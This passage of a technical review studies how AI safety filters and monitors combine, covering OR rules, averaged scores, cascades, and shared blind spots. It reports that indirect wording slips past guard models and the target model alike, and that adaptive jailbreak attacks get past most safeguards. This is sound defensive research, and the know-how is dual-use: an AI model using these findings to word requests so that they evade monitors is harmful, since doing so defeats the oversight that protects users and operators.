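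| Attention probe, Latent Guard | 223 (1.6%) | 250 | 243 | 259 |
| Linear probe, attention probe | 231 (1.6%) | 276 | 232 | 259 |

With each monitor at its own threshold, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard together leaked 108 requests and flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. At that false-positive rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone leaked 116. It leaked 153 at its original threshold, so loosening the threshold accounts for 37 of the 45 leaks that adding WildGuard seemed to prevent. The remaining eight are weak evidence that adding WildGuard helps, given how unstable verdicts are between runs.

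At a shared false-positive budget of 1%, no OR pair beat gpt-oss-safeguard alone. The best pair leaked 163, with a 95% interval of 145 to 180, so it was not clearly worse either. All seven monitors together leaked 184.

Only one of the 21 pairs, the attention probe with Latent Guard, outperformed the better of its two filters used alone, with nine fewer leaks. Two pairs tied with their better filter, and 18 did worse.

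Overlapping misses explain only part of this. Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed more requests together than expected if their misses were independent, but the excess was never more than 23 requests. Even with independent misses, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard together would have let through 149 requests, hardly fewer than 153.

The stricter thresholds did more harm. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 238 requests and WildGuard missed 221, so a second monitor had to catch many of the additional misses before stacking gave any improvement.

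The overlap may be larger in a mixed set of requests, because all 344 requests here have a softly worded version that Gemma answers, and a correlation measured only among them leaves out any overlap caused by that wording. The pairs performed poorly, but Karne gave both monitors the same percentile, so the test doesn't rule out a gain from giving most of the false-positive budget to the stronger one.

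### A second and a third classifier

Leong's study includes a smaller test of how many classifiers are worth adding. An automated attack added 20 tokens of optimised text to each of 100 prompts to make the DeBERTa classifier score them as safe, and 49 scored below its threshold. Leong then checked whether other classifiers would raise an alarm, defined as a second classifier's score differing from DeBERTa's by more than it did on 95% of clean inputs.

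The best single addition, a classifier called Text-Moderation, caught 46 of the 49. Adding Llama Guard 3 brought the total to 48, and a third classifier, ShieldGemma, caught nothing more.

Leong kept each classifier's alarm threshold fixed as more classifiers were added, and warns that the results are therefore an upper bound on what the larger stacks would catch at a fixed false-positive rate. If each classifier raises a false alarm on 5% of clean inputs, two together do so on between 5% and 10%, and three on between 5% and 15%. To keep the combined rate at or below 5% whatever the dependence, each of two classifiers would need a false-positive rate of 2.5%. The two extra detections might be lost at that stricter setting. The attack also targeted only DeBERTa, so it was easier for the other classifiers to detect than an attack designed to fool them all.

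### Combining scores instead of verdicts

The OR rule doesn't account for how close each score came to its threshold. Suppose two filters each flag requests above the 99.5th percentile of harmless traffic. A request at the 99.4th percentile on both filters passes, though few harmless requests score that high on both. Averaging the two percentiles and setting one threshold on the average could catch it. But a request at the 99.9th percentile on one filter and the 50th on the other, which the OR rule would flag, averages about 75 and passes.

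Karne tested this kind of averaging, replacing each score with its rank among harmless prompts to put the two monitors on the same scale. At a 1% false-positive rate, averaging leaked fewer requests than the OR rule in 13 of the 21 pairs. WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard leaked 133 requests, the only result from any pair that beat the best single monitor.

Averaging two monitors' scores beat the better monitor alone in seven of the 21 pairs. In all seven, the monitors' separate leak counts were within 25 of each other. In the other 14 pairs, the counts were at least 51 apart, and averaging did worse than the better monitor. Pairing any monitor with Llama Guard 3, the weakest, did worse than using that monitor alone, because Llama Guard 3's low scores pulled down the average for requests that its partner had ranked as suspicious.

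Madani, Georg and Ross (2012), in *On Using Nearly-Independent Feature Families for High Precision and Confidence*, found a similar pattern in video classification. They trained one classifier on a video's sound and another on its images to recognise which of 30 computer games it showed. Combining the scores more than doubled the share of videos recognised at 99% precision, and the gain tended to be largest when the two classifiers were about equally good. The benefit shrank at looser thresholds, which suggests that combining scores matters most at the strict thresholds that safety filters use.

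They also worked out when agreement between two classifiers is strong evidence. If P₁ and P₂ are the classifiers' precisions, the chance that a case is a false positive when both flag it is

(r_fp / r_p)(1 − P₁)(1 − P₂).

r_p is the rate at which both classifiers flag a case, divided by the product of their separate flag rates. r_fp is the same ratio for false flags, and all rates are taken over the whole test set. Madani and colleagues found that r_fp was often above 1, so even classifiers using different inputs, sound and images, made some of the same mistakes. But r_p was larger still, so the error rate among cases both flagged was lower than the product of the error rates among cases each flagged. An evaluator can estimate both ratios on held-out labelled cases.

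There is a best possible way to combine scores, which statisticians know as the Neyman–Pearson lemma. For any false-positive budget, the rule with the highest recall flags the cases with the largest likelihood ratio,

P(s₁, s₂ | harmful) / P(s₁, s₂ | harmless),

where s₁ and s₂ are the two filters' scores. If the filters are conditionally independent, this is the product of two separate ratios, and the evaluator can estimate each from that filter's scores alone. Otherwise the evaluator needs both scores on the same labelled cases, and a lot of them. Of 10,000 harmless prompts only 100 lie in the top 1% of either score, too few to map how two scores vary together in the region where the threshold will be.

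Logistic regression is a practical compromise. It models the log-odds that a request is harmful as w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b and estimates the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b from labelled cases that both filters have scored. It can give a weak filter a weight near zero, which would avoid the loss of performance that Llama Guard 3 caused in Karne's averages. If two of three filters are near copies, it can also reduce their weights, whereas multiplying separate likelihood ratios would count the same evidence twice.

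*CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) uses logistic regression to combine three signals for screening orders of synthetic DNA: similarity to known toxin sequences, the average rating of five language models, and the similarity of an order's written description to those of known toxins. Hasan allowed no negative weights, so a stronger warning from any signal could never lower the final score. He fitted the weights on one part of the data, set the threshold on another, and tested the combined score on a family of organisms that appeared in neither.

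The language models and the description signal were enough by themselves. Adding sequence similarity caught nothing more and raised the average false-positive rate by half a percentage point, which corresponds to only one harmless protein out of 20 in one of ten tests. Hasan also shows that, with n labelled hazardous cases, the method used to set the threshold can't certify an average miss rate below 1/(n + 1). Certifying a limit of 0.1% therefore requires at least 999 such cases, even if future cases resemble the old ones.

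*Constitutional Classifiers++* provides the best evidence for combining scores in a safety filter. The test used about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract information about weapons of mass destruction, with every system set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4's activations did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A weighted average of their scores did substantially better than either. Averaging the scores of two fine-tuned classifiers of different sizes helped only modestly.

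The probe's scores also had a lower rank correlation with the Haiku classifier's scores than the two fine-tuned classifiers' scores had with each other. *Constitutional Classifiers++* chose the weights on the test set, which favours the combinations, but equal weights were close to the best for combining the probe with the Haiku classifier.

### Cascades

The stacks so far run every filter on every request, whereas a cascade runs a more compute-intensive second filter only on requests that the first one flags. If the filters use c₁ and c₂ units of compute per request, and the first passes on a share e of the traffic, the average compute per request is c₁ + e·c₂. In one cascade from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. The cascade then uses about 43% of the compute needed to run the second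 classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of the cascade's compute, so making that stage more efficient would save much more than passing on fewer requests.

Because the first stage doesn't block anything, it can have a loose threshold. Suppose it sends 10% of harmless requests and 99% of harmful ones to a second filter. If the second filter alone would catch 90% of all harmful requests, the two together would catch between 89% and 90%. The second filter could also wrongly flag one in ten of the harmless requests it received and still keep the total false-positive rate at 1%. However, the harmless requests that reach the second filter are the ones the first filter flagged, and the second may be prone to flag them too.

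If filter B judges only what filter A flags, the cascade has the same false-positive rate as the AND rule, which is 0.01% if the two filters' errors are independent and about 0.41% if φ is 0.40. B wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless requests it receives in the first case and 41% in the second. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the share of blocks that are correct drops from 88% to 16%. An evaluator who measures B's false-positive rate only on ordinary traffic would not detect this difference.

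The fair comparison for a cascade is its more expensive filter run on all traffic at the cascade's false-positive rate. A cascade can be a good choice even if its recall is slightly lower, as long as the operator knows how much recall it gives up for the saving.

### Cascades in production

In Anthropic's earlier system, which wasn't a cascade, one classifier checked the user's input, another checked the model's output as it appeared, and either could block (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). In an automated test on chemical weapons, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

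*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares its own version of that design with three successors. The exchange classifier replaces both classifiers with one that reads the input and output together. The two-stage cascade puts a smaller exchange classifier in front. The production system uses a probe as its first stage, passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and weights the two scores 0.55 and 0.45.

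| System | Compute, relative to the earlier design | Serious vulnerabilities found / attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

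Cascading accounts for only part of the compute savings. The two-stage system needs 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but a factor of three comes from replacing the old Haiku model with an updated one. The further eightfold saving in the production system came with the switch to a probe.

The robustness figures are harder to interpret. The table gives the rate at which attackers found a serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions, so it does not measure recall. One success in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate from 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000, a range that includes the earlier design's 0.0187. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions before testing the two cascades.

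The four systems also differed in their false-positive rates. Anthropic calibrated the earlier design and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but on production traffic the earlier design refused almost twice as many queries as the exchange classifier. (These refusals include any harmful queries that the systems correctly blocked.) Comparing the vulnerabilities found in these two systems understates the exchange classifier's advantage, because attackers found fewer in it even though it refused fewer queries.

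Google DeepMind's cascade for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks uses a probe with two thresholds. The probe allows prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. A language model classifies the rest. The probe can block prompts on its own, unlike a first stage that only sends cases to the next stage, so the language model can't correct the probe's most confident false positives.

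Separate results for the probe and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the language model that worked best in the cascade, show why a combination might help:

| Test set | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | |
| Ordinary coding prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Very long coding prompts | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Cybersecurity questions | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Long conversations about cybersecurity | 19.7% | 11.5% |
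| **Attacks missed** | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Attacks rewritten by a language model | 20.7% | 42.5% |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash. It is better at catching known jailbreaks and wrongly flags fewer harmless cybersecurity questions, but it is much worse at catching attacks spread over a conversation. When the cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, its error was lower than that of either the probe or Flash alone. By sending fewer prompts to Flash, it could still match or beat Flash alone at around a fiftieth of the cost.

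The researchers chose thresholds to minimise a weighted error instead of fixing the false-positive rate, so this comparison does not hold that rate equal across systems. A false flag counts ten times as much as a missed attack if it falls on ordinary traffic, but less than half as much as a miss if it falls on a harmless cybersecurity question. An operator with different priorities might rank the systems differently. The error bars are also wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence that the cascade costs less is much stronger than the evidence that it makes fewer mistakes than Flash.

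## Why filters miss the same cases

In Yang's study, language-model judges missed many of the same harmful actions, while the pattern-matching rules mostly missed different ones. An operator who knew what causes this overlap could look for a second filter that misses different cases instead of testing every candidate. The two main explanations are that some harmful requests may be hard for any filter to recognise, or that the filters may rely on the same cue and fail together when a request lacks it.

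### Some cases are harder than others

The idea that difficulty alone can make failures coincide comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program from one specification and the system uses the majority result. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains that a two-out-of-three vote gives the correct result even if one version fails. The method works only if the teams make different mistakes.

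Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why that is unlikely even if the teams never communicate. Give each input x a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. Two versions written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so their joint failure rate over all inputs is the average of the square, E[θ²]. Multiplying their failure rates gives the square of the average, (E[θ])². The difference is the variance of θ:

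E[θ²] − (E[θ])² = E[(θ − E[θ])²] = Var(θ).

The difference between the joint failure rate and the product of the two versions' separate failure rates is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if every input is equally hard. When some inputs are harder than others, one version's failure is evidence that the input was hard, which makes it more likely that the other version failed too.

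The same thing happens with filters. Suppose that half of all harmful requests have plain wording and half are indirect, and that A and B err independently within each kind:

| | Plain requests | Indirect requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A misses** | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| **B misses** | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| **Both miss** | 0.1% | 6.3% | 3.2% |

Together, A and B miss 3.2% of harmful requests, more than the 2% predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates. Of the requests that A misses, 90% are indirect, and B is also worse at catching indirect requests. B therefore catches only 68% of the requests A misses, compared with 80% of all harmful requests.

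Because A and B have different miss rates, this example needs a slightly more general formula. If a(x) and b(x) are the probabilities that the two filters miss request x, the joint miss rate is

E[ab] = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b).

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies this formula to AI systems that write code and AI systems that check it. Ghanem notes that the covariance can't be negative if a and b both rise with the same underlying difficulty.

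But a request that is hard for one filter may be easy for another. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to versions developed by different methods and showed that diverse methods make simultaneous failure less likely. Suppose that B missed 35% of plain requests and 5% of indirect ones, the reverse of its rates in the table. B would still miss 20% of harmful requests overall, but A and B would both miss only 0.8%, less than half of what independence predicts.

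These models give an evaluator reason to expect overlap, but they are of limited use for predicting how much. Popov and Strigini (1998), in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, point out that the models describe the average behaviour of a randomly chosen pair, while an engineer needs to know about a specific pair. The predictions also depend on how much difficulty varies between cases, which is hard to estimate, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* acknowledges.

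### Tests on programs and language models

In 1986, Knight and Leveson published an experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Each version was extremely reliable on its own, but *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that two or more versions failed on the same input far more often than expected.

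Jack Ganssle, editor of the engineering publication *The Embedded Muse*, adds that each version went through a million automated tests. He quotes the original conclusion, which rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, but only for the problem in the experiment. The result also doesn't show whether the inputs were hard or the programmers thought alike. Ghanem's explanation includes both, since people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places.

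Language models have made it much easier to produce many versions of a program, and researchers have started to repeat the experiment. Ghanem cites two preprints from 2026 that used coding agents in place of programmers and again found substantial overlap in the versions' failures.

Antivirus engines are more like safety filters, because they look for dangerous material and an operator can run several at once. Yang cites two groups, Bishop and colleagues and Gashi and colleagues, who each ran several off-the-shelf engines on the same inputs to measure how much combining them helps.

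In 2025, Goel and colleagues introduced a measure of how often language models agree on mistakes, adjusted for chance. According to Ghanem's summary, they found that errors become more correlated as models become more capable, which they see as a problem for using models to oversee other models. If guard models follow the same trend, each model in a newer pair could score better than those in an older pair, but the newer pair's misses could overlap more.

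According to Yang, Kim and colleagues found that when models from different companies both get a case wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often than not. This suggests that the models share more than a set of hard questions, because two models that only found the same question hard could choose different wrong answers. But the finding doesn't measure how often two filters miss the same request. A filter can be wrong about a harmful request only by letting it through, so two filters that both miss it always give the same answer.

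### Blunt wording as a shared cue

Karne's study suggests that guard models and the target model seem to respond to the same cue, how openly a request states its aim. When requests were worded indirectly, Gemma answered many more of them and all seven monitors caught fewer.

Karne's figures can be used to estimate how much overlap wording alone could produce. WildGuard missed 46% of indirect requests, 12% of direct ones and 1% of blunt ones, and Qwen3Guard missed 60%, 11% and 1%. On a test set with equal numbers of each, they would miss about 20% and 24% overall, and multiplying those rates would predict that both miss 4.7% of requests. If their errors were independent within each wording, both would miss 9.6%, about twice as many. The assumption of independence within each wording fits the results for the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in softer wording, where most pairs of filters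 had nearly independent misses.

Karne examined the models' activations to find out why wording matters. Subtracting a model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average on harmful prompts gives a "harm direction". A request's position along this direction indicates how strongly the model represents the request as harmful. Karne measured this position in units of the standard deviation across ordinary harmless prompts.

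In Gemma, the reading for those 344 requests fell by an average of 3.8 standard deviations from the blunt version to the softer version that Gemma answered. Requests that Gemma answered had average readings of 1.2 to 1.5, depending on the wording, while those it refused had averages of 3.1 to 4.9. Latent Guard applies a threshold of 2.1 to this same reading, so it tends to miss the requests that Gemma answers. A monitor that reads the target model's activations can therefore have the same weakness as the target model.

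The guard models have separate activations but showed a similar pattern. In Qwen3Guard, the harm reading for the 344 requests fell by 2.1 standard deviations. This is only a correlation, so Karne also used steering, which changes the activations directly.

For half of the requests, Karne calculated the average shift in Qwen3Guard's activations from the indirect to the blunt version. Karne then added some or all of that shift while the guard read indirect requests from the other half, without changing their text. These were all requests that Gemma answers, and Qwen3Guard normally flags 26% of them:

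| Size of the shift | Full shift | Harm direction removed | Shift from harmless requests | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| One-fifth | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| Half | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| Full | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

(The figures are the share of requests flagged.)

The guard flagged most of the requests even when Karne removed the harm direction from the shift (third column). For the fourth column, Karne calculated the shift from blunt and indirect versions of harmless requests, and that shift worked almost as well. Blunt wording therefore seems to make Qwen3Guard more likely to flag a request, whether or not it is harmful.

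The test covered only one guard, and removing one direction doesn't remove everything the guard might encode about harm. Karne treats the result as consistent with the shared-cue explanation, not as proof of it. Steering shows only that adding bluntness makes Qwen3Guard flag more. The other monitors all flagged fewer indirect requests, but the steering result doesn't show that a lack of bluntness causes their misses.

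### Retraining a guard to ignore wording

If guards miss indirect requests because of how developers trained them, different training data should help. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and tested it on the other 197, resetting the threshold each time to flag 1% of ordinary WildChat prompts. Each row of the table is a different training set:

| Training data | Recall on indirect requests that Gemma answers | Indirect harmless requests flagged | Harmless requests with a harm word flagged | Average recall on 24 other test sets |
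|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests, all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, with harm words in some harmless requests and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

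Training on all three wordings of the harmful requests raised recall to 98%, but the guard then flagged 16.1% of harmless requests with indirect wording. Indirect wording had appeared only in harmful training examples, so the guard learned to treat it as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings mostly fixed this, and recall was still 89%.

The retrained guard still wrongly flags many harmless requests that contain a harm word, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. This error rate falls by half in the last row but is still 12 times that of the original guard. Llama Guard 3 responded in much the same way. Its recall rose from 5% to 91% with both kinds of request in all three wordings, but it flagged 30% of the harmless requests with a harm word.

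Karne tried a common remedy for such false flags, adding 1,350 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones from OR-Bench, a public test set. Adding them to the training data in the fourth row hardly reduced the false flags on harm words, and average recall on the other test sets fell back to 44%. Adding them to the data in the second row cut recall on the answered requests to 4%. OR-Bench prompts are mostly indirect, so the guard learned that indirect wording is safe. If two developers both used such prompts to reduce false flags, their guards might share this weakness.

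These results are more relevant to stacking than ordinary recall figures are, because the requests that Gemma answers are its own misses as a safety layer. The rise from 24% to 89% is therefore a rise in residual recall, with Gemma as filter A. It doesn't measure what the retrained guard would add to another guard model.

### How much of the overlap comes from difficulty

Yang tried to estimate how much of the overlap in what safeguards miss comes from hard cases, as did Alotaibi and Ahmed. To compare two judges, Yang scored each harmful action by how many of the other checks missed it. If the two judges' misses overlap only because some actions are hard, the overlap should disappear among actions with the same score.

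Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards on two target models. They scored each harmful request by how often the attack succeeded with no safeguard in place, then calculated how much of the average correlation between safeguards remained after adjusting for that score. They excluded pairs that included the guard model, which blocked nearly everything in the main attack.

| Study and setting | Measure of difficulty | Share attributed to difficulty |
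|---|---|---|
| **Yang**, referrals count as catches | Errors of the other two judges | 53.9% |
| **Yang**, referrals count as misses | Errors of the other two judges | 61.8% |
| **Yang**, referrals count as catches | Errors of the other two judges and the rules | 31.8% |
| **Yang**, referrals count as misses | Errors of the other two judges and the rules | 48.1% |
| **Alotaibi and Ahmed**, Vicuna | Attack success without safeguards | 71% |
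| **Alotaibi and Ahmed**, Vicuna, second attack | Attack success without safeguards | 48% |
| **Alotaibi and Ahmed**, Llama-2 | Attack success without safeguards | 34% |

Yang's figures aren't directly comparable with Alotaibi and Ahmed's. Yang reports shares of the excess joint misses, meaning those beyond the number predicted by multiplying the filters' miss rates, while Alotaibi and Ahmed report reductions in average correlation. The estimates also vary widely within each study. Yang's lowest and highest estimates have 95% intervals of 21% to 42% and 55% to 69%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

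Much of that gap comes from how difficulty is measured. The score includes the rules' misses, which carry little information about which actions are hard for a language model. This makes it a weaker measure of difficulty for judges, so the adjustment removes less of the overlap.

Without safeguards, the main attack in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study succeeded on about 74% of requests to Vicuna but only about 15% of requests to Llama-2, which refuses much more readily. The share on Vicuna also depended on the method of calculation, rising from 71% to 83% under a statistical model that gives each request its own level of difficulty.

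Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the main attack several times on Vicuna with no safeguards. The average correlation between the results of two runs was 0.62, because the attack tended to succeed on the same requests each time. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that. The safeguards' failures were far from independent, but shared weaknesses in the safeguards may not be the reason, since a similar correlation appeared without them.

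### Why the verdicts can't separate the causes

More test cases wouldn't settle why the filters miss the same requests, because verdicts alone don't show which requests are hard. In the original worked example, A misses 10% of harmful requests, B misses 20%, and 6.8% get past both. At least two explanations could produce the same table of verdicts. One is that 10% of the requests are hard, A misses 70% of the hard ones and 3.3% of the rest, B misses 92% of the hard ones and 12% of the rest, and their errors are independent within each group. Another is that no request is harder than any other, but B has learned some of A's specific weaknesses.

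An evaluator can even make difficulty explain all of the overlap in any dataset by calling every request that A misses hard and every other request easy. A's verdict is then the same for every request within a group, so it can't correlate with B's there. Treating all requests as equally hard makes difficulty explain none of the overlap. Any share in between depends on how the evaluator defines difficulty.

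Yang avoids the obvious circularity by leaving both judges' verdicts out of the difficulty score. But if all the judges rely on blunt wording, most of them will miss an indirect action, and the score will count their shared reliance on that cue as difficulty. Karne's results are ambiguous in the same way. Indirect requests were harder for every monitor, so indirect wording is a form of difficulty. But retraining made most of these requests easy for Qwen3Guard, so their text contained the necessary information and they had been hard because of what the guard had learned.

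To separate the causes, researchers have to vary one while holding other things fixed. Karne did this by rewording requests and by steering. Yang tested one possible shared weakness by checking whether two judges were more likely to both miss an action when its commands were encoded or otherwise disguised. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the judges were less likely to both miss these actions, but some comparisons had three or fewer joint misses and so could detect only a strong effect.

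Alotaibi and Ahmed expected safeguards to fail together because they all surround the same target model. They concluded that their data were consistent with this explanation but did not require it. They proposed testing it by making the target model's refusals more robust while leaving the safeguards unchanged. If the shared model is responsible, the correlation between the safeguards should fall.

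An operator can measure the joint miss rate without knowing its cause, but the cause affects what to do about it. If the text of a request doesn't contain enough information to show that it is harmful, a second filter that reads the same text will probably miss it too. If the filters have learned the same misleading cue, a different kind of filter or better training data could help.

### Building filters with different misses

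Buying the second filter from a different company is probably the easiest option, but the evidence for it is weak, since it helped little in Yang's study. A likely reason, given by Ghanem, is that different vendors' models usually learn from overlapping public data, even though changing vendor changes the safety training and may change the underlying model.

The evidence is stronger for using a different mechanism. Yang's rules overlapped little with any judge, and in *Constitutional Classifiers++* an activation probe complemented a fine-tuned classifier better than a second fine-tuned classifier did. But Karne's probes work differently from guard models and were just as sensitive to indirect wording. A new mechanism helps only if it depends on different cues and can recognise the harm. Yang's rules often couldn't recognise it in the cloud collection.

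Another option is to give the second filter different information. A filter that reads the target model's answer might catch harm that an indirect request conceals. Two people read a sample of Gemma's answers to Karne's softened requests. One judged 198 of 198 harmful, and the other judged 194 of 200 harmful. However, they also saw the original wording of each request, which an output filter wouldn't see, and Karne didn't test one. Different information also doesn't guarantee different errors, as Madani and colleagues found with sound and image classifiers.

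The operator could also train the candidate on cases that the deployed filter misses. In the earlier example, where half of the requests are indirect, cutting B's miss rate on plain requests from 5% to zero would raise its recall from 80% to 82.5% but lower the joint miss rate only from 3.2% to 3.15%. Cutting B's miss rate on indirect requests from 35% to 30% would raise its recall by the same amount and lower the joint miss rate to 2.75%. The second reduction is nine times as large because A misses indirect requests nine times as often as plain ones.

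This may be why Yang's extra rules for cloud systems improved the rule check's own score without catching anything that three judges had missed. Karne's retraining and the error-correcting probes of Sandoval and Topcu both show that training can recover many of the cases an existing layer misses. Neither tests the proposal directly, because Karne trained on every wording of each request, including the wordings that Gemma refused, and the probes work inside the classifier they correct.

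B's training labels need to come from somewhere other than A, the deployed filter. If A labels B's training data, every harmful request that A misses is labeled safe, and B learns to miss it too. Karne's results also suggest including harmless requests written in the same style as A's misses, so that B doesn't learn to flag the style.

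## Testing the assembled stack

In the worked example, A and C together catch 96% of harmful requests. An evaluator can calculate this from their separate verdicts because both filters read the original request and only block it or pass it on. Many safety layers do more than that. For example, a system prompt reminder to refuse harmful requests changes the target model's answers, so an output filter behind it receives different text than it did when tested alone.

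Attackers also change what they send in response to the defences, so results on a fixed set of cases don't guarantee protection against them. This is why OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes expert teams who try to get past all of the company's defences at once.

### Layers that affect one another

The order of the layers can affect both protection and answer quality, which testing each defence alone can't reveal. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested two defences that modify a prompt before the target model receives it, using five attacks on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. One order cut attack success by an average of 30.5%, and the other by 21.9%. On three other models, the more protective order lowered a quality score for answers to ordinary questions by 13.9%, compared with 9.7% for the other order.

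Luo and Han chose the best defences at each stage and then combined them. They acknowledge that this method yields the best stack only if the stages don't interact, and that two defences that perform poorly alone might work well together.

One layer can also stop another from working. *The Price of Safety* (2026) tested four defences that protect an AI agent's memory from planted falsehoods. When the researchers wrapped all four around one another, one component lost access to the memory and crashed on every question, so they noticed the fault and fixed it before the reported runs. A silent failure could have looked like a valid result. An evaluator should therefore check the logs to confirm that every layer received the cases meant for it and returned a verdict.

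### Three meanings of failing together

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three easily confused quantities. In their study, a behaviour is something harmful that an attacker wants the model to do, and the attacker could request it with many different prompts.

| Quantity | How to measure it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour-level co-vulnerability** | Attack each safeguard separately, with prompts adapted to it | Do the same harmful behaviours get past each one? |
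| **Prompt-level co-failure** | Give every safeguard the same prompts | Do they fail on the same input? |
| **Assembled-stack residual** | Attack the whole stack | What gets past everything? |

The joint miss rate of A and B is the rate at which the same prompt gets past both filters, so it can't be worked out from separate attacks on each. Suppose an attacker attempts 100 behaviours against each filter and succeeds with the same 50 both times. If B catches every prompt that got past A, and A catches every prompt that got past B, none of those prompts gets past the stack. The number of behaviours that succeed against the stack then depends on whether the attacker can find other prompts that neither filter catches, and could be zero, 50 or more.

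The opposite can also happen. Suppose an attacker with limited time finds prompts that get behaviours 1 to 50 past A and behaviours 51 to 100 past B. In these results, no behaviour gets past both filters. But if each prompt would also get past the other filter, the stack lets through all 100 behaviours.

Even testing each filter separately on the same prompts may not predict how the stack performs. If A rewrote prompts instead of blocking them, B would receive the rewritten prompt and might miss a request it would have caught in the original wording.

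### Seven safeguards and an undefended baseline

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model. They used 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and an automated attack that adapted to each safeguard. They did three independent runs, for 300 attempts per safeguard, and used a language model to judge whether each answer was harmful.

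| Safeguard | What it does | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | Leaves only the target model's own refusals | 74% |
| **Likelihood filter** | Flags text that the target model finds improbable | 72% |
| **Token-anomaly filter** | Flags unusual surface features, without using a model | 74% |
| **Early-layer probe** | Classifies activations from an early layer of the target model | 75% |
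| **Middle-layer probe** | Classifies activations from a middle layer | 73% |
| **Priming prompt** | Adds a system prompt that encourages refusal | 75% |
| **Perturbation aggregator** | Has the target model answer several altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% |
| **Guard model** | Classifies prompts and answers against a safety policy | 3% |

Only the guard model and the aggregator clearly reduced attack success. The attacks on safeguards had a larger search budget than the attack on the unprotected model, so the two rates of 75% don't mean that those safeguards made the model less safe.

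The attack involves chance, so the baseline for comparing safeguards is the average correlation between runs with no safeguard, which was 0.62 (the three pairs of runs had correlations of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56). Two safeguards that did nothing would also have a correlation of about 0.62, so only a higher correlation suggests a weakness specific to those safeguards.

The runs also need independent random numbers. In an earlier version of the study, the attacks on different safeguards used the same random numbers, so two safeguards that blocked nothing could face an identical attack and appear more alike than they were.

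Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, and no pair was distinguishable from the baseline. Only five pairs exceeded 0.62, by at most 0.026, while the three baseline correlations differed from each other by up to 0.094. Without the baseline, an evaluator might conclude that these safeguards share serious weaknesses.

That doesn't make the safeguards independent. The confidence intervals for individual pairs were also wide, typically spanning about 0.34, so a moderate excess could have gone undetected.

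The six pairs that included the guard model had correlations between 0.01 and 0.11. The guard model stopped nearly every attack, so its results varied too little for a meaningful correlation.

### Filters that never fire

To measure failures on the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed took the 800 final prompts from one run, 100 from the attack on each safeguard and 100 from the attack on the unprotected model. They sent all 800 through every safeguard and also to the target model with no safeguard:

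| Safeguard | Prompts blocked, out of 800 | φ with the unprotected model |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood filter** | 0 | 1.00 |
| **Early-layer probe** | 0 | 1.00 |
| **Token-anomaly filter** | 7 | 0.98 |
| **Middle-layer probe** | 30 | 0.94 |
| **Priming prompt** | 0 | 0.65 |
| **Perturbation aggregator** | 0 | 0.44 |
| **Guard model** | 786 | 0.07 |

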